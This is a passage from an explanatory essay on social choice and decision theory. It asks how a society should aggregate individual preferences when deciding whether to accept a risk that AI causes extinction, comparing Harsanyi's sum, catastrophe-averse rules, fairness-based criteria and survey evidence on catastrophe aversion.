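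The planner can still be cautious about the number adopted. With a single estimate p, the planner's rule reduces to one that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed. The planner considers every other probability q as well, but adds a penalty D(q, p) that grows with the distance between q and p. If AI that goes well counts as 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the value of going ahead is the lowest value of

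(1 − q) + D(q, p).

Suppose the planner adopts an estimate of 10.5%. With relative entropy, the usual measure of distance, the lowest value occurs when q is about 24%. After the penalty, AI is worth 0.834, compared with 0.861 for life without it, so the planner refuses. This planner would accept AI only at estimates up to 8.7%, instead of 13.9%. A heavier penalty would bring the limit back towards 13.9%, and a lighter one would lower it further.

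Much therefore depends on whose estimate the planner adopts. Mudekereza shows that the planner can combine estimates if people have different tastes, at least some of their beliefs overlap, and their ranges have a particular shape around each person's best estimate. The planner then averages the best estimates, giving more weight to people with narrower ranges. This would lead society to accept too much risk if the people who felt surest that AI was safe were also the most mistaken.

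### Unsure about the stakes

People may also be unsure of their own utilities. Ben might not know whether his cutoff is 4% or 6%, because he is unsure how much a good AI future would improve his life. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who each have a set of possible utility functions. Under the Pareto condition, every utility function that society uses must be a weighted sum of functions from its members' sets.

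Suppose the risk is known, Ana's cutoff is between 30% and 40%, Ben's is between 4% and 6%, and Carla's is between 1% and 3%. If AI that goes well counts equally for everyone, the social cutoff could be anywhere from 11.7% to 16.3%. The Pareto condition would let society adopt 16.3% as its only cutoff. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) shows that the dual condition prevents this by requiring society to represent every combination of its members' possible utilities. If the weights are equal for every combination, society would have to keep the whole range, and it would be undecided at a risk of 14%. The dual condition does not produce a dictator here, unlike its counterpart for unknown probabilities.

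### Unknown links between risks

The probability of catastrophe can be unknown even when each person's own risk is known, because nobody may know whether the harms will occur together. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone. A planner can protect two of them completely and leave the third to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of standing. Either way, the expected number of collapses is one. Unequal protection guarantees exactly one collapse. Equal protection might also lead to exactly one, but it could instead carry a one-in-three chance that all three buildings fall together.

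Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in a standard model of this kind, making protection more equal always makes the total loss more ambiguous. A planner who follows the maxmin rule and especially dislikes large losses will therefore protect two buildings and sacrifice the third. A planner who uses Harsanyi's sum has no such reason to prefer unequal protection, because if one person lives in each building and dying is equally bad for all three, the expected total is the same however the collapses are linked.

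## Is everyone dying together worse than the same risk borne separately?

If people care only about their own fate, Harsanyi's sum gives the same value to a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a separate 10% chance of death for each person. The first is a common risk, which kills everyone or no one. The second is an independent risk, as when AI causes accidents that kill people one by one. Among eight billion people, the independent risk would almost certainly kill 800 million, give or take 100,000, while the common risk has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of ending humanity.

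### Why the sum ignores the difference

Take two people who each have a utility of 1 if they live and 0 if they die:

| | Both live | One lives | Both die | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common 10% risk | 90% | 0% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Independent 10% risk | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.8 |

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, however closely the risks are linked. Each person contributes 0.9 in both rows, so the totals match. The Pareto condition leads directly to the same conclusion, because if each person is indifferent between the two risks, society must be too.

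Jones acknowledges that the growth model has this feature, but adds that "many people have the instinct that these two risks should not be symmetric". He says this instinct could lead to lower cutoffs.

People who care about each other may prefer to share a risk rather than bear it separately. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has the same chance of survival however the family divides itself, but if they all take the same plane, there is little chance that some will be left to mourn the others. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both.

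Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. Someone averse to catastrophes wants the two leaders to fly separately, while someone with the opposite preference wants them to fly together. Harsanyi's sum is neutral between the two arrangements if people care only about themselves.

### Requiring Pareto only for independent risks

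Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018), in *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle*, work out how a society could care about common risks and still stay close to Harsanyi. They keep expected utility for individuals and for society, and assume that people care only about their own outcomes. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The population is so large that no single person affects the average. They then replace the full Pareto condition with three axioms:

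- **Restricted Pareto.** If everyone finds one independent lottery at least as good as another, society does too. A sure outcome counts as an independent lottery.
- **Strict Pareto.** Suppose each person has the same independent chance of their best outcome and otherwise gets their worst. Society prefers that chance to be higher.
- **Anonymity.** Giving one group their best outcomes and everyone else their worst is as good as doing the same for any other group of equal size.

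A society satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximises the expected value of φ(average utility), where φ (phi) is some increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is relative utilitarianism, a form of Harsanyi's sum.

The proof depends on the law of large numbers, by which independent risks cancel out in a large population. If a million people each toss a coin, very nearly half of them get heads. The argument has three steps:

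1. By Anonymity, when some people have their best outcome and the rest have their worst, only the share of winners matters to society. Call society's value for a share x of winners φ(x).
2. If each person has an independent 60% chance of winning, 60% of the population will win. Strict Pareto says that a 60% chance is better than a 50% chance, so φ(0.6) is greater than φ(0.5). The same goes for any other pair of chances, so φ is increasing.
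3. Now take any sure outcome. Replace each person's utility with an independent chance of winning equal to that utility, so that someone with 0.9 gets a 90% chance. Everyone is indifferent to the change, so by Restricted Pareto society is too. The share of winners will equal the average utility, so the original outcome has a value of φ(average utility).

When risks are independent, the average utility is known in advance. Society therefore ranks independent lotteries by their average expected utility, as Harsanyi's sum does, whatever the shape of φ. The shape matters for common risks, because the average itself is uncertain. For example, suppose φ is the square root function, and winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0. An even chance that everyone wins or everyone loses then has a value of 0.5, while independent coin tosses have a value of √0.5, or about 0.71.

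This curve breaks the full Pareto condition, because society prefers the independent tosses even though everyone is indifferent between them and the shared toss. For society to be indifferent in every such case, φ(pa + (1 − p)b) must equal pφ(a) + (1 − p)φ(b) for any two averages a and b and any probability p. Only a straight line satisfies this, so full Pareto requires Harsanyi's sum.

The map argument for Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that φ must be straight here, because it relies on mixing lotteries. If one coin toss decides which of two independent lotteries everyone faces, the result is a common risk, which restricted Pareto does not cover. Al-Najjar and Pomatto give the example of a drug that may or may not work. Patients' results are independent once we know whether it works, but until then they all share that uncertainty.

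In a finite population, independent risks do not cancel out completely, so a society with a curved φ satisfies Restricted Pareto only approximately. If two people each face an independent 10% risk of death, the expected square root of their average utility is 0.937, compared with 0.949 if each has a sure utility of 0.9. With 1,000 people the gap is about 0.00001, and with eight billion it is negligible.

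### When society refuses what everyone wants

Suppose everyone has a utility of 1 if AI succeeds, 0.9 without AI and 0 if AI kills everyone. Each person would accept a risk of up to 10%, and so would society if φ is linear. If φ is a square root, developing AI at risk p has a social value of 1 − p and forgoing it has a social value of √0.9, or about 0.949, so society would accept a risk of only up to about 5.1%.

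| φ(x) | Social cutoff for a common risk | Social cutoff for independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 19% | 10% |
| x | 10% | 10% |
| √x | 5.1% | 10% |
| Fourth root of x | 2.6% | 10% |

The axioms require only that φ be increasing, so the cutoff for a common risk can be anywhere strictly between 0% and 100%, even though everyone's own cutoff is 10%. Restricted Pareto therefore allows a regulator the separate margin of caution that full Pareto forbids.

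At a common risk of 7%, every person has an expected utility of 0.93 with AI and 0.9 without it. Everyone therefore wants to go ahead, but the society with the square root refuses. If each person faced the 7% risk independently, the same society would go ahead, even though AI would then be sure to kill about 560 million people. It prefers those deaths to a 93% chance that nobody dies and a 7% chance that everyone does.

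### Is the refusal defensible?

The simplest objection is that the refusal harms every living person and, if only living people count, helps nobody. Refusing at a 7% risk is as bad for each person as raising their own risk of death to 10%.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, give a deeper defence of Pareto in this case. They also think the full condition goes too far, partly because under it society must ignore how people's fates are linked. But their own version, Pareto for equal risk, restricts it in the opposite way. As in their puzzle about attitudes to risk, it applies only when, in every possible outcome, everyone is as well off as everyone else. They argue that a risk to society is then the same as a risk to each member, so society has no extra information that could justify overruling people.

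Al-Najjar and Pomatto's axioms thus drop the Pareto condition where Fleurbaey and Zuber think it is most compelling. The two restrictions cannot both hold if φ is curved, because when everyone has the same utilities, Pareto for equal risk makes society rank shared gambles by their expected utility, which again requires φ to be a straight line.

Those who want society to be more cautious need a reason why survival matters beyond its worth to each person. In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) also apply Pareto only to independent risks. They argue that a planner should care about people's happiness but also coordinate their behaviour to avoid disasters for society as a whole. They cite the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who thought spreading risks would be especially "appealing if the fate of the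 human race were at stake".

The example of the President and Vice President suggests one such reason. They fly separately, whatever they would prefer, because the country needs a leader, so the separation protects people who are not on the plane. But if AI could kill everyone, every living person is exposed to the risk, and the only others to protect are those not yet born. Society could add their welfare to the sum directly, and would then not need to weaken the Pareto condition for their sake.

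Someone might still hold that the survival of humanity, with its knowledge and culture, is valuable even if it is better for nobody. Al-Najjar and Pomatto's theorem can represent this view. Let φ(x) equal x plus a fixed bonus b whenever x is above zero, and let φ(0) be 0. The social cutoff is then 0.1/(1 + b). A cutoff of 5.1% requires a bonus of about 0.95, so survival itself would have to be worth nearly as much as the welfare of everyone alive in the good AI future.

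The bonus seems a better way to express an interest in survival than the square root, which makes society cautious about every shared risk. With the square root, society would prefer a sure utility of 0.898 for everyone to a coin toss that gives everyone either 0.8 or 1, although everyone prefers the toss and nobody's life is at stake. With the bonus, society departs from its members' judgment only when extinction is possible. It must still explain to them why it is giving up a gain they all want for something that benefits none of them, though this is easier if it does so for the sake of future people.

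Rheinberger and Treich mention another common objection to rules of this kind, that people whom a policy cannot affect may still influence the decision. Suppose an AI system threatens only half the population, whose three utilities are the same as before. With the square root, the social cutoff is 8.6% if the other half is safe and has a utility of 1, but 5.1% if the other half has already died. A utilitarian would say that the others' fate is irrelevant to a risk they do not share. But anyone who cares about humanity's survival will want the last surviving half to be more careful, so the objection gives them little reason to reject such a rule.

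### Equal risks and catastrophes

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion can conflict with a preference for sharing risk equally. Suppose an agency can leave each of two people with an independent 10% risk of death, or protect one completely and leave the other with a 20% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but the equal split carries a 1% chance that both people die, which can't happen if one is protected. Anyone who always prefers the more equal split must therefore accept a higher chance of both dying.

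Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, so it is not an argument against caution about extinction. Everyone faces the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and lowering that chance for everyone leaves it equal.

Bommier and Zuber built catastrophe avoidance into a formula for society's utility. Their society consists of successive generations, and a generation that never exists has a utility of 0. Besides Restricted Pareto, they assume that the order of the generations does not matter and that the welfare of past generations does not affect choices about later ones. Society then either adds up utilities or uses a formula that, for two generations, is

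u₁ + u₂ − ε × u₁ × u₂.

If ε is positive, society is averse to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich apply the formula to two people who each have a utility of 1 if alive and 0 if dead. If a coin toss determines whether both live or both die, the value is ½ × (2 − ε), or 1 − ε/2. If it determines which one of them lives, the value is 1, so a catastrophe-averse society prefers this second gamble, which guarantees one survivor.

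In the AI example with ε = 0.5, this formula gives a social cutoff of 7% for two people but only 0.16% for ten. With eight billion people, society would accept almost no risk unless ε were extremely small. Al-Najjar and Pomatto avoid this by applying φ to average utility, which does not grow with the population.

Under this formula, aversion to catastrophe can also make society give less weight to improvements in the distant future, even though society treats all generations alike when nothing is uncertain. Suppose each generation has the same utility u, the world has a 0.1% chance of ending after each one, and ε × u is 0.02. A gain to one generation then counts for about 2.1% less than the same gain to the generation before it. Only 0.1 percentage points of this come from the chance that the later generation never exists. The rest arises because a late generation exists only if humanity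 has already lasted a long time, and society then has less to fear.

*Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) used preferences of this type to study a collapse caused by pollution. It found that the usual model and the multiplicative one can fit the same economy when pollution does no harm. According to Méjean and colleagues in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, the choice between the two models greatly affects how much pollution society should prevent once collapse is possible.

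### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Some regulators assume that many deaths at once are worse than the same risk borne separately. Several European countries limit how often accidents of a given size may happen, and the tolerable frequency can fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Surveys mostly suggest the opposite. Of the 19 results about human lives that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting catastrophes, three show aversion and three are mixed.

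One of the three findings of aversion comes from *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), in which Hammerton and colleagues tested Keeney's question directly. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each of the 100. Both options have an expected death toll of one, but the independent risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

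In a study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. In a study of road safety, Rheinberger estimated that people weighed an accident by the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. By that estimate, one accident that killed 100 people would be about as bad as 48 accidents that killed one person each.

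The type of danger may matter. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to catastrophes when they asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread and cannot control. Fairness matters too. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a double dose, leaving those islanders with a 5% risk and the rest with a 15% risk. All but one chose equal doses, although this made a large number of deaths slightly more likely. Participants nearly always preferred the options they called fairer.

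The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain result. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version by James Druckman that mentioned both, 43% chose the certain result.

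These studies asked people to choose for others in imaginary situations, but *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) put people's own money at stake. At a university in Rome, 91 participants each received €20 and faced a 5% chance of losing it. They stated the most they would pay to remove this risk, both when each person had a separate draw and when a single draw decided for everyone. On average they offered €2.21 for the separate risk and €1.92 for the common one, so they seem to have feared the common risk less. The participants were mostly students, and the reported test statistics do not match the sample size, so the result needs repeating.

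None of this shows how people feel about extinction. Most of the survey questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people find it hard to grasp how much worse a larger number of deaths is. Losing €20 together is also very different from dying together, since the participants could earn more money later.

If people dread extinction more than their own deaths, society can respect this without weakening the Pareto condition. Suppose each person gives ordinary death a utility of 0 but extinction a utility of −0.5. The highest AI risk they would accept falls from 10% to 0.1/1.5, or 6.7%, and the highest risk society would accept falls with it. If society then refuses a 7% risk, everyone agrees with the refusal.

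A society that instead chose φ to match the majority view in the surveys would use a function that curves upwards, such as x². It would accept an extinction risk of up to 19%, so at a 15% risk it would go ahead with AI even though every member wanted to stop.

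## Must society itself maximise expected utility?

The best-known objection to Harsanyi's last assumption, that society maximises expected utility, is about fairness. Two patients have equal claims to a single donated kidney, and a doctor can give it to the first patient or toss a coin. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance. But if each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, the expected total is 1 either way. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967.

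Independence rules out preferring the coin toss. If society is indifferent about which patient gets the kidney, a coin toss between the two outcomes must be exactly as good as either. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) point out in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that this preference also violates statewise dominance. Whichever way the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney, which is no better than giving it to the first patient.

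In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) describe a court ruling that fits Diamond's view. A seaman named Holmes was tried for helping to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841, and the judge held that those on board should have drawn lots.

### A catastrophe that kills half of humanity

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill half of humanity and leave the other half unharmed. Everyone has a utility of 1 if they survive with AI, 0.9 without AI and 0 if AI kills them. In one version, everyone knows in advance which half would die, while in the other the victims would be random.

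If the risk of catastrophe is p, the average expected utility is 1 − p/2 in both versions, so Harsanyi's sum gives a social cutoff of 20% in both. Each person would also accept a risk of up to 20% if the victims are chosen at random. But if everyone knows who would die, the people in danger would accept only up to 10%, while the others would accept any risk.

Epstein and Segal developed a criterion that treats the two versions differently. They keep expected utility for individuals, strong Pareto and continuity, but replace independence for society with two other axioms:

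- **Randomisation preference.** Suppose society is indifferent between two lotteries, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second. Society then prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one.
- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse. The same holds for any other pair of chances.

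They proved that society must then rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, containing only the utilities themselves, their squares and their pairwise products. The function must rise with each person's expected utility. It must also favour compromise, so that the midpoint between two equally good distributions of expected utility is always better than either.

When utilities run from 0 to 1, one function that satisfies these axioms is the average of 2u − u², where u is a person's expected utility. If the average of u is m, this equals m(2 − m) minus the variance of u, so for a given m, unequal expected utilities lower the score. Giving the kidney to one patient scores 0.5, and tossing a coin scores 0.75. Views that value equality of expected utilities in this way are called ex ante egalitarian.

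With this function, the social cutoff is still 20% if chance would pick the victims of the AI catastrophe, but it falls to 14.1% if everyone knows who would die. That is still higher than the 10% risk that the people in danger would accept.

### Changing the plan after the coin lands

Critics reply that such a society could never finish tossing coins, because once the first patient had won the toss, the society would still prefer another toss to giving that patient the kidney.

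The same problem could arise with AI. At a 17% risk, society would go ahead with the programme if the victims were to be selected at random. If a reliable forecast then showed which half of humanity would die, the cutoff would fall to 14.1% and society would cancel the programme, whichever half it was. As under a veto rule, the decision depends on when the forecast arrives.

Myerson (1981) studied this dependence on timing in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* and proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both a linearity condition and Pareto optimality. Harsanyi's sum gives a cutoff of 20% both before and after the forecast.

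Epstein and Segal answer that society should take into account the chances people have already had. The patient who lost the toss had an equal chance and so no longer has an equal claim. After a toss, society should still judge the whole plan, including what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

They illustrate this with two people who share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

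Under this plan, the winner of the toss would have 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, so a society that judged the situation afresh after the toss would break its promise to the winner. A society that also counted the other possible result of the toss would keep the plan, because the change would lower the winner's expected utility from 7 to 6 and raise the loser's only to 7.5, reducing the product of expected utilities from 49 to 45.

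This makes the criterion consistent, but it is harder to accept in the AI example. Society would go ahead at 17% even after the forecast. It would tell the people named in the forecast that they had once had an even chance of being in the other half, even though they would still be alive and society could still cancel the programme.

### Harsanyi's and Broome's replies

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. According to Mongin and Pivato, Sen answered that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are.

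Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If some people are in danger from AI because of where they were born, they too had a chance of being born somewhere safer. Epstein and Segal accept that nature's lottery can count, but argue that this supports their view. If surgeons could swap organs without cost or risk, then whenever someone's kidney failed, society could pick a healthy person at random and force the two to exchange kidneys. One person would be ill either way, so a society that adds up utilities would be indifferent to the swap, while a society that took nature's lottery into account would refuse to hold a second one.

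But Epstein and Segal do not say when society should start counting people's chances, so the criterion cannot yet settle the AI case. If society starts before birth, the known victims of the AI catastrophe may already have had a fair chance, and the cutoff is 20%. If it starts today, the cutoff is 14.1%.

Broome includes fairness in the description of the outcome. Dying after a fair lottery is then a different outcome from dying without having had a chance, and society can prefer the lottery while obeying expected utility. For example, if dying without a fair chance has a utility of −0.1 instead of 0, Harsanyi's sum gives a cutoff of 18.2% when everyone knows who would die, and 20% when chance picks the victims. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply, but say it leaves open how to redescribe outcomes and whether this is possible without contradiction. The reply could also make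 the axiom empty, since almost any preference fits expected utility if we describe the outcomes finely enough.

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people's attitudes to chances may offer another explanation. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, the coin toss has a total value of 1.2, which beats the value of 1 from giving the kidney to one of them outright. Caution of the kind Buchak describes has the opposite effect. If each patient squares probabilities, a 50% chance is worth only 0.25 to each, and the coin toss has a total value of 0.5.

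Others reject Diamond's intuition itself. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal opposes the view of Diamond, Broome and others that fairness applies directly to how risks are distributed.

### Equality of final outcomes

Someone who cares about equality may care more about how people end up than about their chances, a view called ex post egalitarianism. In the simplest version, society takes the square root of each person's final utility and maximises the expected sum. This is consistent with expected utility theory, but when everyone shares the same fate, society refuses some risks that all its members would accept, as it does when it maximises the expected square root of average utility.

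The economist Marc Fleurbaey found a way to avoid this in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). He uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome, which is the level of utility that would be just as good for society if everyone had it. With the square-root function, we average the square roots of people's utilities and then square the result. If one of two people has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, the equivalent is (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25, so this outcome is as good for society as one where both have 0.25.

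Fleurbaey's criterion maximises the expected value of this equivalent. The argument for it assumes statewise dominance, Pareto for equal risk, and the Pareto condition for choices without risk. It has two steps:

1. Replace each possible outcome with one in which everyone has its equally distributed equivalent. Society finds each replacement as good as the original, so by statewise dominance the new lottery is as good as the old one.
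2. Everyone is now equally well off whatever happens, so by Pareto for equal risk society must follow their shared preference, which is to maximise expected utility.

So society maximises an expected value even though Fleurbaey assumed only dominance. To avoid that conclusion, a critic has to reject dominance, as Diamond's intuition requires, or overrule the preferences of people who all share the same fate.

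Suppose two people each face a 50% chance of death:

| How the risks are linked | Both live | One lives | Both die | Fleurbaey's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| Exactly one dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |

The expected number of deaths is the same in each row, but the shared catastrophe scores best because it never leaves one person dead and the other alive. Aversion to common risks is a reason to rank it lower. Fleurbaey suspects that this aversion comes from worry about later generations.

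The criteria give these social cutoffs for an AI catastrophe:

| Who would die | Harsanyi's sum | Epstein–Segal example | Sum of square roots | Fleurbaey with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 10% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Half, picked by chance | 20% | 20% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Half, known in advance | 20% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

On Fleurbaey's criterion, killing half of humanity is three-quarters as bad as killing everyone. The criterion does not account for whether the victims had a fair chance, so Diamond's objection still applies. Fleurbaey sets the objection aside by assuming, like Broome, that the final utilities already include any value a fair lottery has.

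Concern for equality can also make society less cautious. On a scale where AI that goes well counts as 1 for each of Ana, Ben and Carla, life without AI counts as only 0.65 for Ana, well below the others. AI would remove this inequality, so the social cutoff for extinction risk rises from 13.9% to 14.6% under Fleurbaey's criterion and to 20.4% under the Epstein–Segal function.

### Overruling people who do not know their fate

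If the risk is 15% and chance would pick the victims, everyone wants to go ahead, but Fleurbaey's society refuses. He argues that unanimity counts for less when it depends on ignorance. Two people may each be indifferent between a sure 2 and a coin toss that will give one of them 4 and the other 0. Society knows that one of them will lose, though not which, and the loser would have preferred the 2.

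This argument is strongest when society is certain of the final distribution. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, society does not know whether anyone will die, so it has less of an informational advantage over its members.

A harder problem, which rules averse to common risks share, is that the result may depend on people whom the choice cannot affect. Suppose as many people lived in the past as are alive today, and each had a utility of 0.5. Including them lowers the cutoff for the extinction of the living from 10% to 7.1%, even though AI cannot affect the dead.

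We might therefore require society to follow the unanimous preference of any group whose members share the same risk, if everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected. Fleurbaey proved that this condition and statewise dominance together lead back to a weighted sum of expected utilities. Three plans show why, each giving the first and second person's utilities:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
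| Plan 2 | 4.01 and 2 | 0.01 and 2 |
| Plan 3 | 2.99 and 2.99 | 0.99 and 0.99 |

The first person prefers Plan 2 to Plan 1, and the second is unaffected. Both prefer Plan 1 to Plan 3. Society should therefore rank Plan 2 above Plan 3. But however the coin lands, Plan 3 has almost the same total as Plan 2 and divides it equally. A society averse to inequality would prefer Plan 3 in both cases, so by dominance it cannot rank Plan 2 higher.

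Fleurbaey admits there is probably no easy answer. He suggests that we may reasonably worry about falling below our ancestors' standard of living, much as advocates of sustainability do. Society could also leave the dead out, but its judgments would then depend on when it made them. Fleurbaey and Zuber find a similar effect with a later version of the criterion. A society that uses this version may pay more than a utilitarian one to prevent a climate catastrophe that would leave people worse off than the current generation, but less to prevent one that would not.

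### Combining the two kinds of equality

Mongin and Pivato describe a compromise by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler. Society takes several sets of weights, each covering every person in every possible state, and scores a lottery by its lowest weighted average. In Mongin and Pivato's example, a coin toss that gives both people 1 or both 0 scores 0.5. A toss that decides which of them gets 1 scores 0.4, and giving the 1 to a known person scores 0.3. Society thus prefers that both people get the same outcome and, if only one can get 1, that a fair lottery decides who. Fleurbaey objects that such compromises combine the faults of both approaches.

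The table shows what each criterion keeps and drops:

| Criterion | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | Ex ante Pareto, social expected utility, statewise dominance | None of these |
| Epstein–Segal | Ex ante Pareto | Social expected utility, statewise dominance |
| Sum of square roots | Social expected utility, statewise dominance | Ex ante Pareto, even when everyone shares the same fate |
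| Fleurbaey | Social expected utility, statewise dominance, Pareto for equal risk | Ex ante Pareto when fates differ |
| Compromise in Mongin and Pivato's example | Pareto for equal risk | Social expected utility, statewise dominance, ex ante Pareto when fates differ |
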